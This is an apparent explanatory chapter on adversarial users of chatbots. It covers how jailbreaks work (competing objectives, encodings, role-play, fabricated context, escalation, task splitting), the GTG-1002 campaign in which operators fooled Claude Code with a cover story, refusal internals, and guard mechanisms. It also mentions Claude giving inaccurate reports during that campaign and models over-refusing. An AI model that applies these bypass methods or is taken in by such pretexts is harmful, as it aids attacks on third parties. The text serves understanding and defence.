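For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They classified 1,405 of these (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly based on the tags users had given them. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

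The 1,405 prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced an average of nine each. These 3.5% of accounts produced about 250 prompts, roughly 18% of the total.

The 9.3% is a share of posted prompts, and it depends heavily on which sources the team searched. Jailbreaks made up 0.6% of the prompts from AIPRM, a general prompt library, 4.6% of those from the website FlowGPT, and all of those from JailbreakChat, a site for collecting them. The count also leaves out people who copied a jailbreak without posting one. Copying could work well at the time. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded in 95% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one of which had been online for more than 240 days.

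These results are for models from 2023. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of four companies' models by the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that developers now patch widely shared prompts, so an exact copy is less likely to work. The researchers adapted and combined public techniques instead of copying prompts. Expert-guided combinations worked much more often than random ones, but random ones still broke two of the four models.

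### Researchers, bounty hunters and a withheld jailbreak

Independent researchers often count as adversarial users even when they only want to help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that testing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, so a researcher without permission takes a legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted to the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Some researchers publish their findings on social media instead.

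In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. He included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model without a confidentiality agreement. It did so after an alleged jailbreak reportedly led the US government to suspend access to the model.

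This is first-hand testimony, but from people with a stake in the matter. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and the essay argues for an independent body to handle such reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of the bounty programmes, so their claims about those terms are well supported. Their suggestion that developers ignore some reports for fear of lawsuits is more speculative.

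Secrecy also makes hobbyists' claims hard to assess. In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak that he was withholding. Outsiders can't test a prompt they haven't seen, so his claim isn't evidence about a model, though he may have such a jailbreak and there are good reasons not to publish it. Timm and colleagues also kept their full transcripts from the public, but they published their method, success criterion and counts, and gave the transcripts to the companies concerned.

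Someone who has been paid a bug bounty may still be acting in bad faith. Anthropic reports that one criminal who stole companies' data and extorted them also claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims.

### Customers, criminals and states

The man who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevy Tahoe for $1 may be a mild example of a customer seeking an advantage. Companies can seek advantages on a larger scale through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of a competitor's model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of copying its models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its accusation calls for some caution. Requests made for distillation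 can be ordinary, such as questions about programming, because the developer objects to how the answers are used.

The criminal cases involve people with a wide range of skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. A later Anthropic report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who, working alone in the spring of 2026, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. For a month the hacktivist ran Claude entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Using stolen keys bills the requests to someone else, so an attacker's budget is a poor guide to how much they can do.

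It can also be hard to say which category an attacker belongs to. Anthropic describes an espionage operation against roughly fifty organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and one of them was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has case studies of romance scams, other frauds and covert influence operations. OpenAI's summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that the people behind such operations usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models for different steps. Each company may therefore see only part of an operation.

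In October 2026, OpenAI reported banning accounts from Russia and Iran. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a Russian front organisation whose Latin American employees apparently thought they were doing honest research. The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of them under the names of seven invented journalists. Editing an article is one of the most common chatbot tasks, and such a request gives a model no reason to refuse. These users were adversarial because OpenAI forbids covert influence operations, though they may not have needed a jailbreak.

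In all these reports, companies describe misuse of their own products. The reports include only the misuse the companies noticed, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". The companies also have an interest in appearing vigilant. Outside sources sometimes partly support their accounts. For example, Anthropic notes that Microsoft described the same hotel Wi-Fi attack that a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had used. The operators' own claims can be unreliable too. OpenAI could not corroborate everything in the Russian group's internal reports, and found the group asking its models for incidents it could falsely take credit for.

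### GTG-1002 and models as attackers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group's human operators picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They then used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to do most of the hacking.

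Claude's safety training should have led it to refuse, so the operators deceived it. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said Claude was helping with defensive testing. They also built software in which Claude split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and passed these to other instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the instances carrying them out did not see the wider purpose.

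The operators intervened mainly to approve major steps. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's reports to the operators were often wrong, listing credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check them.

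Anthropic's published account names no victims and reproduces none of the conversations. The company inferred how much of the work Claude did from the speed and volume of requests, and outsiders can't check that estimate or the attribution to China. Anthropic has some interest in portraying its model as formidable, and its report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence. But the company also admits that a simple cover story got past its safeguards, which it would have little reason to invent. The basic story seems credible, though the percentages given for Claude's share of the work are less trustworthy.

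GTG-1002 also involved a model attacking models, in the limited sense that one instance of Claude wrote the deceptive requests that other instances received. The operators still set the goal. Automation mainly increases the number of attempts they can make. At its peak the operation sent several requests a second, whereas Inie's hobbyists might spend an afternoon on one attack. The criminal who planted instructions in a test environment later used similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in about four days, with AI agents doing much of the work. Researchers also automate the writing of jailbreaks, and *Don't Listen To Me* includes a prototype for this.

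### How much use is adversarial

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scores each one's risk from 0 to 100. Account holders' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

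The 832 accounts don't show what share of Claude's users are adversarial. The team selected them from the banned accounts because it had enough detail about them, and they cover only cyber misuse. Calculating the share would require the total number of accounts and an estimate of how many adversarial users Anthropic missed.

It would also matter whether the share was of users or of requests. If a fraction $a$ of users are adversarial and each sends $k$ times as many requests as an ordinary user, their share of requests is

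$$\frac{ak}{1 - a + ak}$$

If one user in 10,000 were adversarial and automation let them send 1,000 times as many requests as other users, adversarial users would send about 9% of all requests.

### Hard cases

A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, may need code that a classifier blocks. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic blocks some activities outright, such as developing ransomware, but lets verified defenders do other work that attackers also do. A tester who disguises a request instead of applying for verification is an adversarial user, because Anthropic means to keep unverified people from getting that help. This may seem harsh on an honest professional, but a user's claim to be one isn't enough, since GTG-1002's operators made the same claim.

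A novelist might ask a chatbot for a scene in which a character poisons someone. If the chatbot refuses and the novelist explains that the scene needs suspense but no chemistry, they are correcting the chatbot's mistake, since developers don't generally mean to prevent crime fiction. But if they rephrase the request to get a recipe that would really work, they are an adversarial user, even if they sincerely want realism, because the recipe would be just as dangerous in a novel.

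The definition is most uncomfortable to apply when someone in a crisis asks about ways to harm themselves, is refused and tries again. They may rephrase because they think the chatbot misunderstood, or because they want to talk. But if they invent a reason, such as research for a nursing course, to get information that the developer meant to withhold, they meet both parts of the definition. "Adversarial" then describes what they are doing to the safeguard and implies no blame. Treating them like a criminal and closing the account would be a bad mistake, because they are the person at risk.

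Harm can also occur without adversarial intent. Guru and colleagues imagine a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that spreads by itself. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. The researchers' score adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact, so the beginner's case still scores above zero.

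### Why the text rarely reveals intent

A defender and an intruder can send the same request, word for word. What the wording can show is how much more often one group uses it than the other. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the sender of a text $t$ is malicious:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid t)}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid t)} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{legitimate})} \times \frac{P(t \mid \text{malicious})}{P(t \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

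Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about scanning networks wants to break into one, and a certain wording is ten times as common among intruders as among everyone else. The odds that someone using that wording is an intruder are then 10:999 instead of 1:999, so blocking it would still stop about 100 legitimate users for every intruder.

An adversarial user can also learn which wordings look suspicious and avoid them. As their requests come to resemble everyone else's, the last fraction in the formula approaches 1, and the text no longer helps distinguish them from legitimate users. Splitting up a task has the same effect, because each piece is something legitimate users often ask for.

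Better evidence usually comes from outside any single message. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 from its sustained pattern of activity, and its verification programme relies on who the user is. Neither kind of evidence is foolproof. The French-speaking hacktivist rotated stolen keys so that the attack requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners.

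## What a jailbreak is and why it works

A user needs a jailbreak only when a safeguard would block the request as written. Some adversarial users, such as the Iranian operation that had ChatGPT polish its articles, may never be refused.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, give a definition that suits experiments. Let $P$ be a request for something the developer trained the model to refuse. A jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic answer to $P$ by sending a modified prompt $P'$. If someone asks about a bomb and the model explains how to make a bath bomb, the attack has not succeeded. Wei and colleagues didn't grade the answers for quality or accuracy, so an attack can count as successful even if the advice is poor.

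### What the word leaves out

Prompt injections come from an outsider, not the user, and may ask for something no safeguard forbids, such as forwarding an email, which does harm only because the user didn't want it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against that. Not everyone separates prompt injection from jailbreaking. In January 2024, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, classed jailbreaking under "direct prompt injection", which the programmer Simon Willison called a misclassification. The distinction seems worth keeping because the two problems need different defences, even if a planted instruction can itself contain a jailbreak.

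People can also retrain an open-weight model, or edit its weights, until it stops refusing. This changes the model itself, so it isn't a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues exclude both weight changes and attacks on the training data from their benchmark. Users of a hosted model can't normally alter its weights, but when the weights are public, weight changes may be a bigger concern than jailbreaks.

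Some surprising outputs are ones the developer never meant to prevent. Anthropic gives the example of techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt. The company doesn't try to stop this, and it publishes those prompts itself. But the same technique can be a jailbreak when a deployer has put something confidential in the system prompt.

### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. One, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt for which refusing would be both an implausible continuation and a failure to follow instructions.

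The conflict is visible in the quantity that OpenAI's early method made large when it trained a model on human rankings. In simplified notation it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{web text})\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and it is the only term that rewards a refusal. The second term is a penalty that grows as the new model $\pi_\theta$ moves away from the earlier model $\pi_0$. The third term rewards the model for predicting ordinary web text. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of the last two terms.

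Without the third term, this quantity has a known best solution, in which the model keeps the earlier model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends on the score. The odds of complying rather than refusing are then

$$\frac{\pi(\text{comply})}{\pi(\text{refuse})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{comply})}{\pi_0(\text{refuse})} \times e^{-(r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{comply}})/\beta}$$

Suppose the earlier model complies with a harmful request nine times out of ten, and the exponent is $-7$. The trained model then complies about 0.8% of the time. Now suppose the attacker demands a form of reply that makes a refusal a thousand times less likely as a piece of text. If the scores stay the same, the model complies about 89% of the time. The effect of safety training hasn't weakened in this example, but the attacker's demand outweighs it. Real models only approximate the formula, and an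 odd prompt can change the scores too.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, most of which the model refused when asked plainly. One attack required the reply to begin in a way that made a refusal awkward. It succeeded on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was neutral. Another attack banned the usual wording of a refusal and succeeded on 25%, but on none when the researchers reversed its rules. These controls suggest that the attacks worked by making refusals unlikely, since prompts of similar length and strangeness without that feature succeeded much less often.

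### Mismatched generalization

The other explanation is that safety training doesn't cover everything a model can do. Pre-training draws on far more varied text than safety training does, so a model may understand a form of input in which it was never trained to refuse.

Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned Base64 in pre-training and could follow instructions written in it. An attack based on Base64 got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 34% of requests, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, because it mostly couldn't make sense of the input, and 91% of its replies were too muddled to classify. GPT-4's greater capability thus made it less safe against this attack. Wei and colleagues predicted that more such gaps would open as models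 grew, for example with another simple cipher that GPT-4 could not yet follow reliably but a successor might.

Encoding a request is only one way to make it differ from the safety training examples. A request can also be unusual because it asks for the answer in a data format or appears among many unrelated tasks.

These models are three years old, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The explanations are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both and tests mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model resists individually. But Wei and colleagues proposed them as hypotheses about training they could not inspect, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the specific reasons for failures as insufficiently understood.

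The two explanations also call for different repairs. More varied safety examples should narrow a gap in coverage, but they don't remove a conflict built into the training objective. Wei and colleagues doubted that training against known attacks would close even the coverage gap. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, yet for each of the 32 requests at least one of their other attacks worked. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play, so it had probably learned to react to the role-play itself. In 2026, Maple and colleagues found that three of the larger systems they tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. They suggest that these systems may also be refusing whatever looks like a jailbreak.

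### Refusal in the first few words

Wei and colleagues studied the model without examining its internals. Researchers using open-weight models have since looked at how refusal works inside them, starting with where in a reply safety training takes effect.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment". To measure how deep the training goes, researchers give a safety-trained model and its base model the same prompt $x$ and the same first part of a reply, $y_{<k}$, and compare the probabilities the two assign to the next token:

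$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

$D_k$ is zero if the two models would choose the next token the same way. In the models of the time, it was large for the first few tokens of a reply and small afterwards, so the trained model differed from the base model mainly in how it started its replies. The paper also reports that a base model without safety training became about as safe as a trained one when its replies began with a few words of refusal. Once a refusal has started, even a base model tends to continue it, and the same is true of a reply that has started to comply.

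This adds a detail to the competing-objectives explanation. An attack only has to overcome safety training at the start of an answer, because the model's habit of continuing text then helps the attacker. This also explains how a model can look safe in routine tests and fail when anything disturbs its first words.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) confirms that the behaviour is shallow but finds that the model's recognition of harm is not. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points inside a reply and read the model's internal state there. The further into a harmful reply they inserted it, the more clearly the state differed from that of a harmless reply. Information about the harm was therefore present while the model went on answering, though it was much clearer at the inserted markers than at the words of the answer.

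*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow alignment as a known fact about current models, but shows that training can change it. The trained model writes an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. When the researchers compared this model with its untrained version, the difference was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Tampering with the opening of the response should therefore have less effect. But the decision still comes early, and a user who can mislead the model during its assessment would presumably get the answer.

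### Refusal as a direction

As a model processes text, it represents what it has read so far as long lists of numbers called activations. Any list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, so a difference between two kinds of text can appear as a direction. The researchers behind *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) averaged the activations for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

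$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they lost much of their ability to refuse when the researchers removed the part of their activations along $\mathbf{r}$. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ made the models refuse harmless requests. This isn't a jailbreak, because it requires access to the model's internals, but it suggested that refusal depended on one simple feature and that a prompt might succeed by weakening it.

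Later research has challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal and similar behaviour, including refusing to help with crime, declining because a question is incomplete, and wrongly refusing a harmless request. They computed a direction for each kind and the cosine similarity between every pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to 0.

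Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, with the choice of direction mainly affecting how the model words its refusal. The effects of removing a direction varied more. Without the safety direction, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests but still declined 30% to 50% of those that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. The original finding therefore describes the effect of an intervention fairly well, but is less accurate about how refusal works. The three models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test on commercial models.

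*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes an internal signal that a request is harmful from an internal signal to refuse it. The harm signal can be read at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed on, so the model answered anyway. Persuasive prompts sometimes reversed the harm signal as well. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five families of models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two signals were furthest apart in the late layers. The paper suggests that certain attacks may work through this gap, and it proposes training that ties the signals together. That training might help when the harm signal is on but the model doesn't refuse, though it can't help much when the prompt has changed the harm signal itself.

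### Families of attack

Researchers don't agree on how to classify jailbreaks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) divides them into seven families, including tampering with training data. Maple and colleagues exclude such tampering and sort single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, classifying each attack only once. The six families below are broad enough to fit most schemes, and real attacks often belong to several.

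| Family | Main mechanism | Where the input is out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | Competing objectives | Outside a narrow assistant's task, though often not a general chatbot's |
| Unusual formats and encodings | Mismatched generalization | Unlike safety training, and unlike tests in plain wording |
| Appeals to authority | Competing objectives, or a changed judgement of harm | Often nowhere |
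| Fabricated context | Both | Unlike safety training and most tests |
| Gradual escalation | Both | Only as a whole conversation |
| Splitting a task | Neither fits well | Only as a whole set of requests |

Role-play creates a conflict between the instruction to stay in character and the training to refuse. Fiction is a legitimate and popular use of chatbots, so developers can't simply treat it as suspicious. Role-play has been an obvious target for safety training since 2023, but it was still among the most effective kinds of attack that Maple and colleagues tried on open-weight models in 2026.

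Unusual formats and encodings can defeat a classifier as well as the main model. If the classifier is a smaller model that can't decode the text, it can't detect harmful content in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards have to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they call safety-capability parity.

An appeal to authority gives the model a reason to help, such as a professional role or someone's permission. GTG-1002's operators used one when they claimed to be testing security. A false claim may look exactly like one a real professional would write, so it needn't be out-of-distribution in any of the three senses. A model that accepts it isn't necessarily reasoning badly, because helping might be right if the claim were true, and a chatbot usually can't check.

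An attacker can fabricate context that makes compliance look normal, such as a record of earlier replies that the model never gave. Pre-training taught the model to continue patterns, and safety training probably included few conversations in which the assistant had already given in. How much an attacker can fabricate depends on access. Wei and colleagues assumed someone using a chat window, who can't alter the system prompt or the history. Timm and colleagues include both among the things an attacker can manipulate, along with the results returned by tools, which models sometimes treat as more authoritative than the user.

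Gradual escalation starts with innocent questions and moves towards the forbidden subject. One such technique, Crescendo, could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges, according to Microsoft research cited by Kumari in *Explained*, an article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes the weakness to both of Wei's mechanisms: following a user's lead from one turn to the next is part of being helpful, and safety training at that time contained few long conversations. Success rates can be much higher over several turns than in single-message tests.

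Jailbreaks that split a task into harmless parts are the hardest to explain in these terms. Wei and colleagues classify splitting sensitive words as mismatched generalization, because the model still has to piece together a request it would otherwise refuse. But when an attacker splits up the work itself, as GTG-1002 did, the model may never receive a forbidden request. Training the model to refuse better will not fix this, because the harm comes from combining the parts, and only the attacker sees the combination.

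### Why developers can't patch attacks one by one

Wei and colleagues found that simple attacks were much more effective when combined. On Claude v1.3, three techniques succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of the requests when used separately, and on 66% when used together. The most elaborate combination succeeded on 81% of the requests on Claude v1.3 and 94% on GPT-4.

Timm and colleagues turned this into a system for the AI Security Leaderboard. They collected techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, added a few of their own, and reduced them to 67 components. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone. Another 21 are augmentations, such as a persona or an appeal to false authority, which support the attack without containing the request. The remaining components are 17 transforms, which change the form of the text or turn it into an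 image, and 6 fixed follow-up messages.

An attack needs one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transform and at most one follow-up. If every selection were possible, the number of attacks would be

$$23 \times 2^{21} \times 18 \times 7 \approx 6.1 \text{ billion}$$

The counts of 18 and 7 each include the option of using none. Many components don't fit together, but Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million combinations that do. A developer who blocked a thousand a day would need over 270 years to block them all, and each new augmentation that fits with everything else would double the total.

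The 100 million combinations share 67 parts, so they are not 100 million separate weaknesses. Many of the parts add nothing to an attack's success or even reduce it. Training against one combination may also protect against similar ones, and a safeguard that recognises a dangerous answer can stop every attack that leads to it. The tests found no universal jailbreak for two of the four companies' newest models. But there are still too many combinations for a list of known prompts to work as a defence. Patching a widely shared prompt has a limited effect because the underlying technique can return in another combination.

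### Narrow and universal, static and adaptive

A narrow jailbreak, unlike a universal one, works on only one or a few requests. The boundary between them is a convention. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains, such as biological threats or cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses a looser definition, in which the same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains.

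In June 2026, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from public use. The model has since returned. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the government stressed that the report came from a trusted partner. A narrow jailbreak forces an attacker to start again for each new question, which matters a great deal for a project with many steps. Breadth is one of several factors that determine how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks also considers how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find the technique.

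Timm and colleagues call an attack static if it never changes in response to the system under test, even if a language model wrote it or it includes a scripted second message. An adaptive attack uses the system's replies to decide what to try next. Wei and colleagues used the term differently. Their "adaptive attack" counted as a success if any of 28 prepared attacks worked, and it reached 100% on both models. That is a good measure of what a persistent user with a fixed collection of attacks could do, but a real adaptive attacker could also invent new ones.

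### Can developers eliminate jailbreaks?

In its January 2024 report, NIST found "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to such attacks. Since then, several researchers have argued that none is possible, at least for models built the way they are now.

In the formula for the odds of complying, the last factor can be very small but never zero, so any reply that was possible before safety training remains possible after it. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such training support-preserving, and argue that adding filters with limited computing power may still leave some harmful output. In their experiments, the rate of harmful output levelled off above zero, but they identified harm largely by keywords, so those figures deserve little weight. The argument is sound but limited, because even a reply with one chance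 in a trillion trillion is possible. The practical risk depends on whether an attacker can find a prompt that makes a harmful reply likely.

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, address that point. They treat a prompt as a set of numbers $X$ that can change by tiny amounts, and look for changes that make the model more willing to answer without altering its reading of the request as harmful. In their notation,

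$$R_Y(X) = P_{\perp}\big(J(X)^{*}\, Y\big)$$

$Y$ is an internal direction that separates answering from refusing. $J(X)^{*}$ translates it into the changes to the prompt that would move the model along that direction. $P_{\perp}$ then removes the part of those changes that would affect whether the request registers as harmful. If anything is left, it can push the model towards answering while the request still registers as harmful. The experiments showed the same gap between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

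For no slope to remain, certain parts of the network would have to meet exact mathematical conditions, or other parts would have to cancel their effects while still handling ordinary requests well. Chen and colleagues conclude that, if their assumptions hold, safety and usefulness trade off against each other. But people type whole words and can't adjust a prompt by tiny amounts, so the result shows that a slope exists without establishing whether any real sentence can follow it.

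Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters outside the model. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to seal but take a set amount of computing to open. They show that a model can exist for which an attacker can hide harmful instructions in a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to open the puzzle, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model can't detect it, assuming the cryptography is secure.

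Ball and colleagues admit that the model in this proof behaves in a contrived way, but they point out that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts that had seemed theoretical led to the theft of over $60 million. The warning is fair, but they prove only that some models can't be protected by a fast filter, which doesn't mean that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them. A similar theorem about checking the model's answers applies only when harm is hard to recognise in the answer itself, which isn't true of a plain recipe for a nerve agent. The proofs also don't settle what safeguards inside the model can do, and Ball and colleagues think judgement has to happen there.

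CNAS argues informally that a model learns from examples which requests to refuse and which to answer, that the boundary it learns is never perfect, and that an attacker can look for the errors. This is probably the most persuasive of the arguments because it assumes so little. A chatbot that refuses everything has no jailbreaks, so the claim is really that no broadly useful model can be completely robust.

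Even that may depend on how developers build models. Wei and colleagues suggested bringing human values into pre-training instead of adding them afterwards. Dutt and colleagues think closing the gap may require changing what a model can represent. If a model had never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous and couldn't work it out, no prompt would get the method from it. But much dangerous knowledge is also useful, particularly in computer security, where defenders and intruders need many of the same skills.

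The other side of the dispute mostly concedes the principle and argues about how much effort an attack takes. CNAS itself holds that developers can harden a system until successful attacks are rare. It cites a January 2026 result in which red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences and found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. The proofs don't contradict that result, because they concern whether a jailbreak exists, not how long it takes to find. But the advantage can shift quickly between attackers and defenders. In February the UK's AI Security Institute published a stronger adaptive method that needs only a system's replies, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Timm and colleagues tried only static attacks on the same model around the end of June and found none.

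## Guard mechanisms and how well they hold

A request to a large commercial chatbot usually has to pass several guard mechanisms before the user receives an answer. Developers use several because each one misses different attacks, but the misses usually overlap. A disguise that gets past one classifier often gets past another trained on similar examples, and adversarial users search for such disguises. If three mechanisms each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past all three would be $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, if their mistakes were unrelated, and 10% if they all missed the same attacks. The real figure is probably somewhere in between.

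### Checks before the model answers

Access rules take effect before anyone types a prompt. A developer can ask users to prove who they are, reserve some abilities for approved organisations, or release a model to a few customers first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, gives the example of offering verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. An identity check can establish who a user is more reliably than a prompt can, but it doesn't show what that person will do with the answer. It also fails when someone uses another customer's account, as the hacktivist with the stolen API keys did. Checking people takes staff and time, and it shuts out legitimate users who can't prove their profession or would rather not.

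An input classifier examines the prompt and can block it before the main model responds. Developers can instruct an ordinary language model to label prompts or train a model specially for the job. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an instructed model is quick to set up and easy to adjust, but its cost rises with traffic, and it tends to miss a task that a user splits into harmless-looking steps or spreads over several accounts. A specially trained classifier takes longer to build but is usually cheaper to run. Neither kind has access to the answer, and some prompts turn out to be dangerous only once the answer begins.

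If the prompt gets through, the main model receives it together with the system prompt. Developers can train models to rank these instructions so that safety rules take priority over what the user wants. A system prompt takes little effort to write and can cover things that no general safety classifier does, such as the pharmacy chain's ban on treatment advice. But trained models only tend to follow the ranking, so it can fail. Many services also let paying customers write the system prompt, so an attacker who is a customer can control that part of the input too.

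### Keeping a narrow assistant on its topic

A deployer with a narrow task can add a guard that checks the subject of a request instead of its harmfulness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) mentions a filter of this type at OpenAI, where a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and passes those that do to a classifier that uses more compute. The pharmacy could instead use a subject check to decide which questions its assistant answers. A small model would check whether each question is about opening hours, stock, leaflets or prescriptions, and the assistant would reply to anything else with a fixed sentence.

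A separate topic classifier would probably stop the wedding speech and the requests for Python code. It wouldn't stop the run of leaflet questions that add up to a dosing plan, because each one is on topic. It has an advantage over a system prompt because it doesn't have to follow instructions in the user's message, but a question about fractions disguised as part of a compliance audit may still mislead it.

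A fixed check in ordinary software is enough to enforce a rule like the car dealer's minimum price. The check always gives the same result for the same input and adds almost no delay, but it misses violations that depend on context.

Topic guards also have false positives. A customer who asks whether a hay fever tablet will make them drowsy at a wedding should get an answer from the leaflet, but a crude filter might block the question because it mentions a wedding. Deployers should test a guard on real customer questions before relying on it.

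### Refusals and internal signals

When a model refuses requests itself, it acts as its own guard, so the guard interprets each request as well as the model does and takes the whole conversation into account. But the model has no information about who is typing or what the same person asked in another conversation. Refusing takes almost no extra computation. The drawback is over-refusal, when a model trained to be cautious turns away legitimate medical or technical questions.

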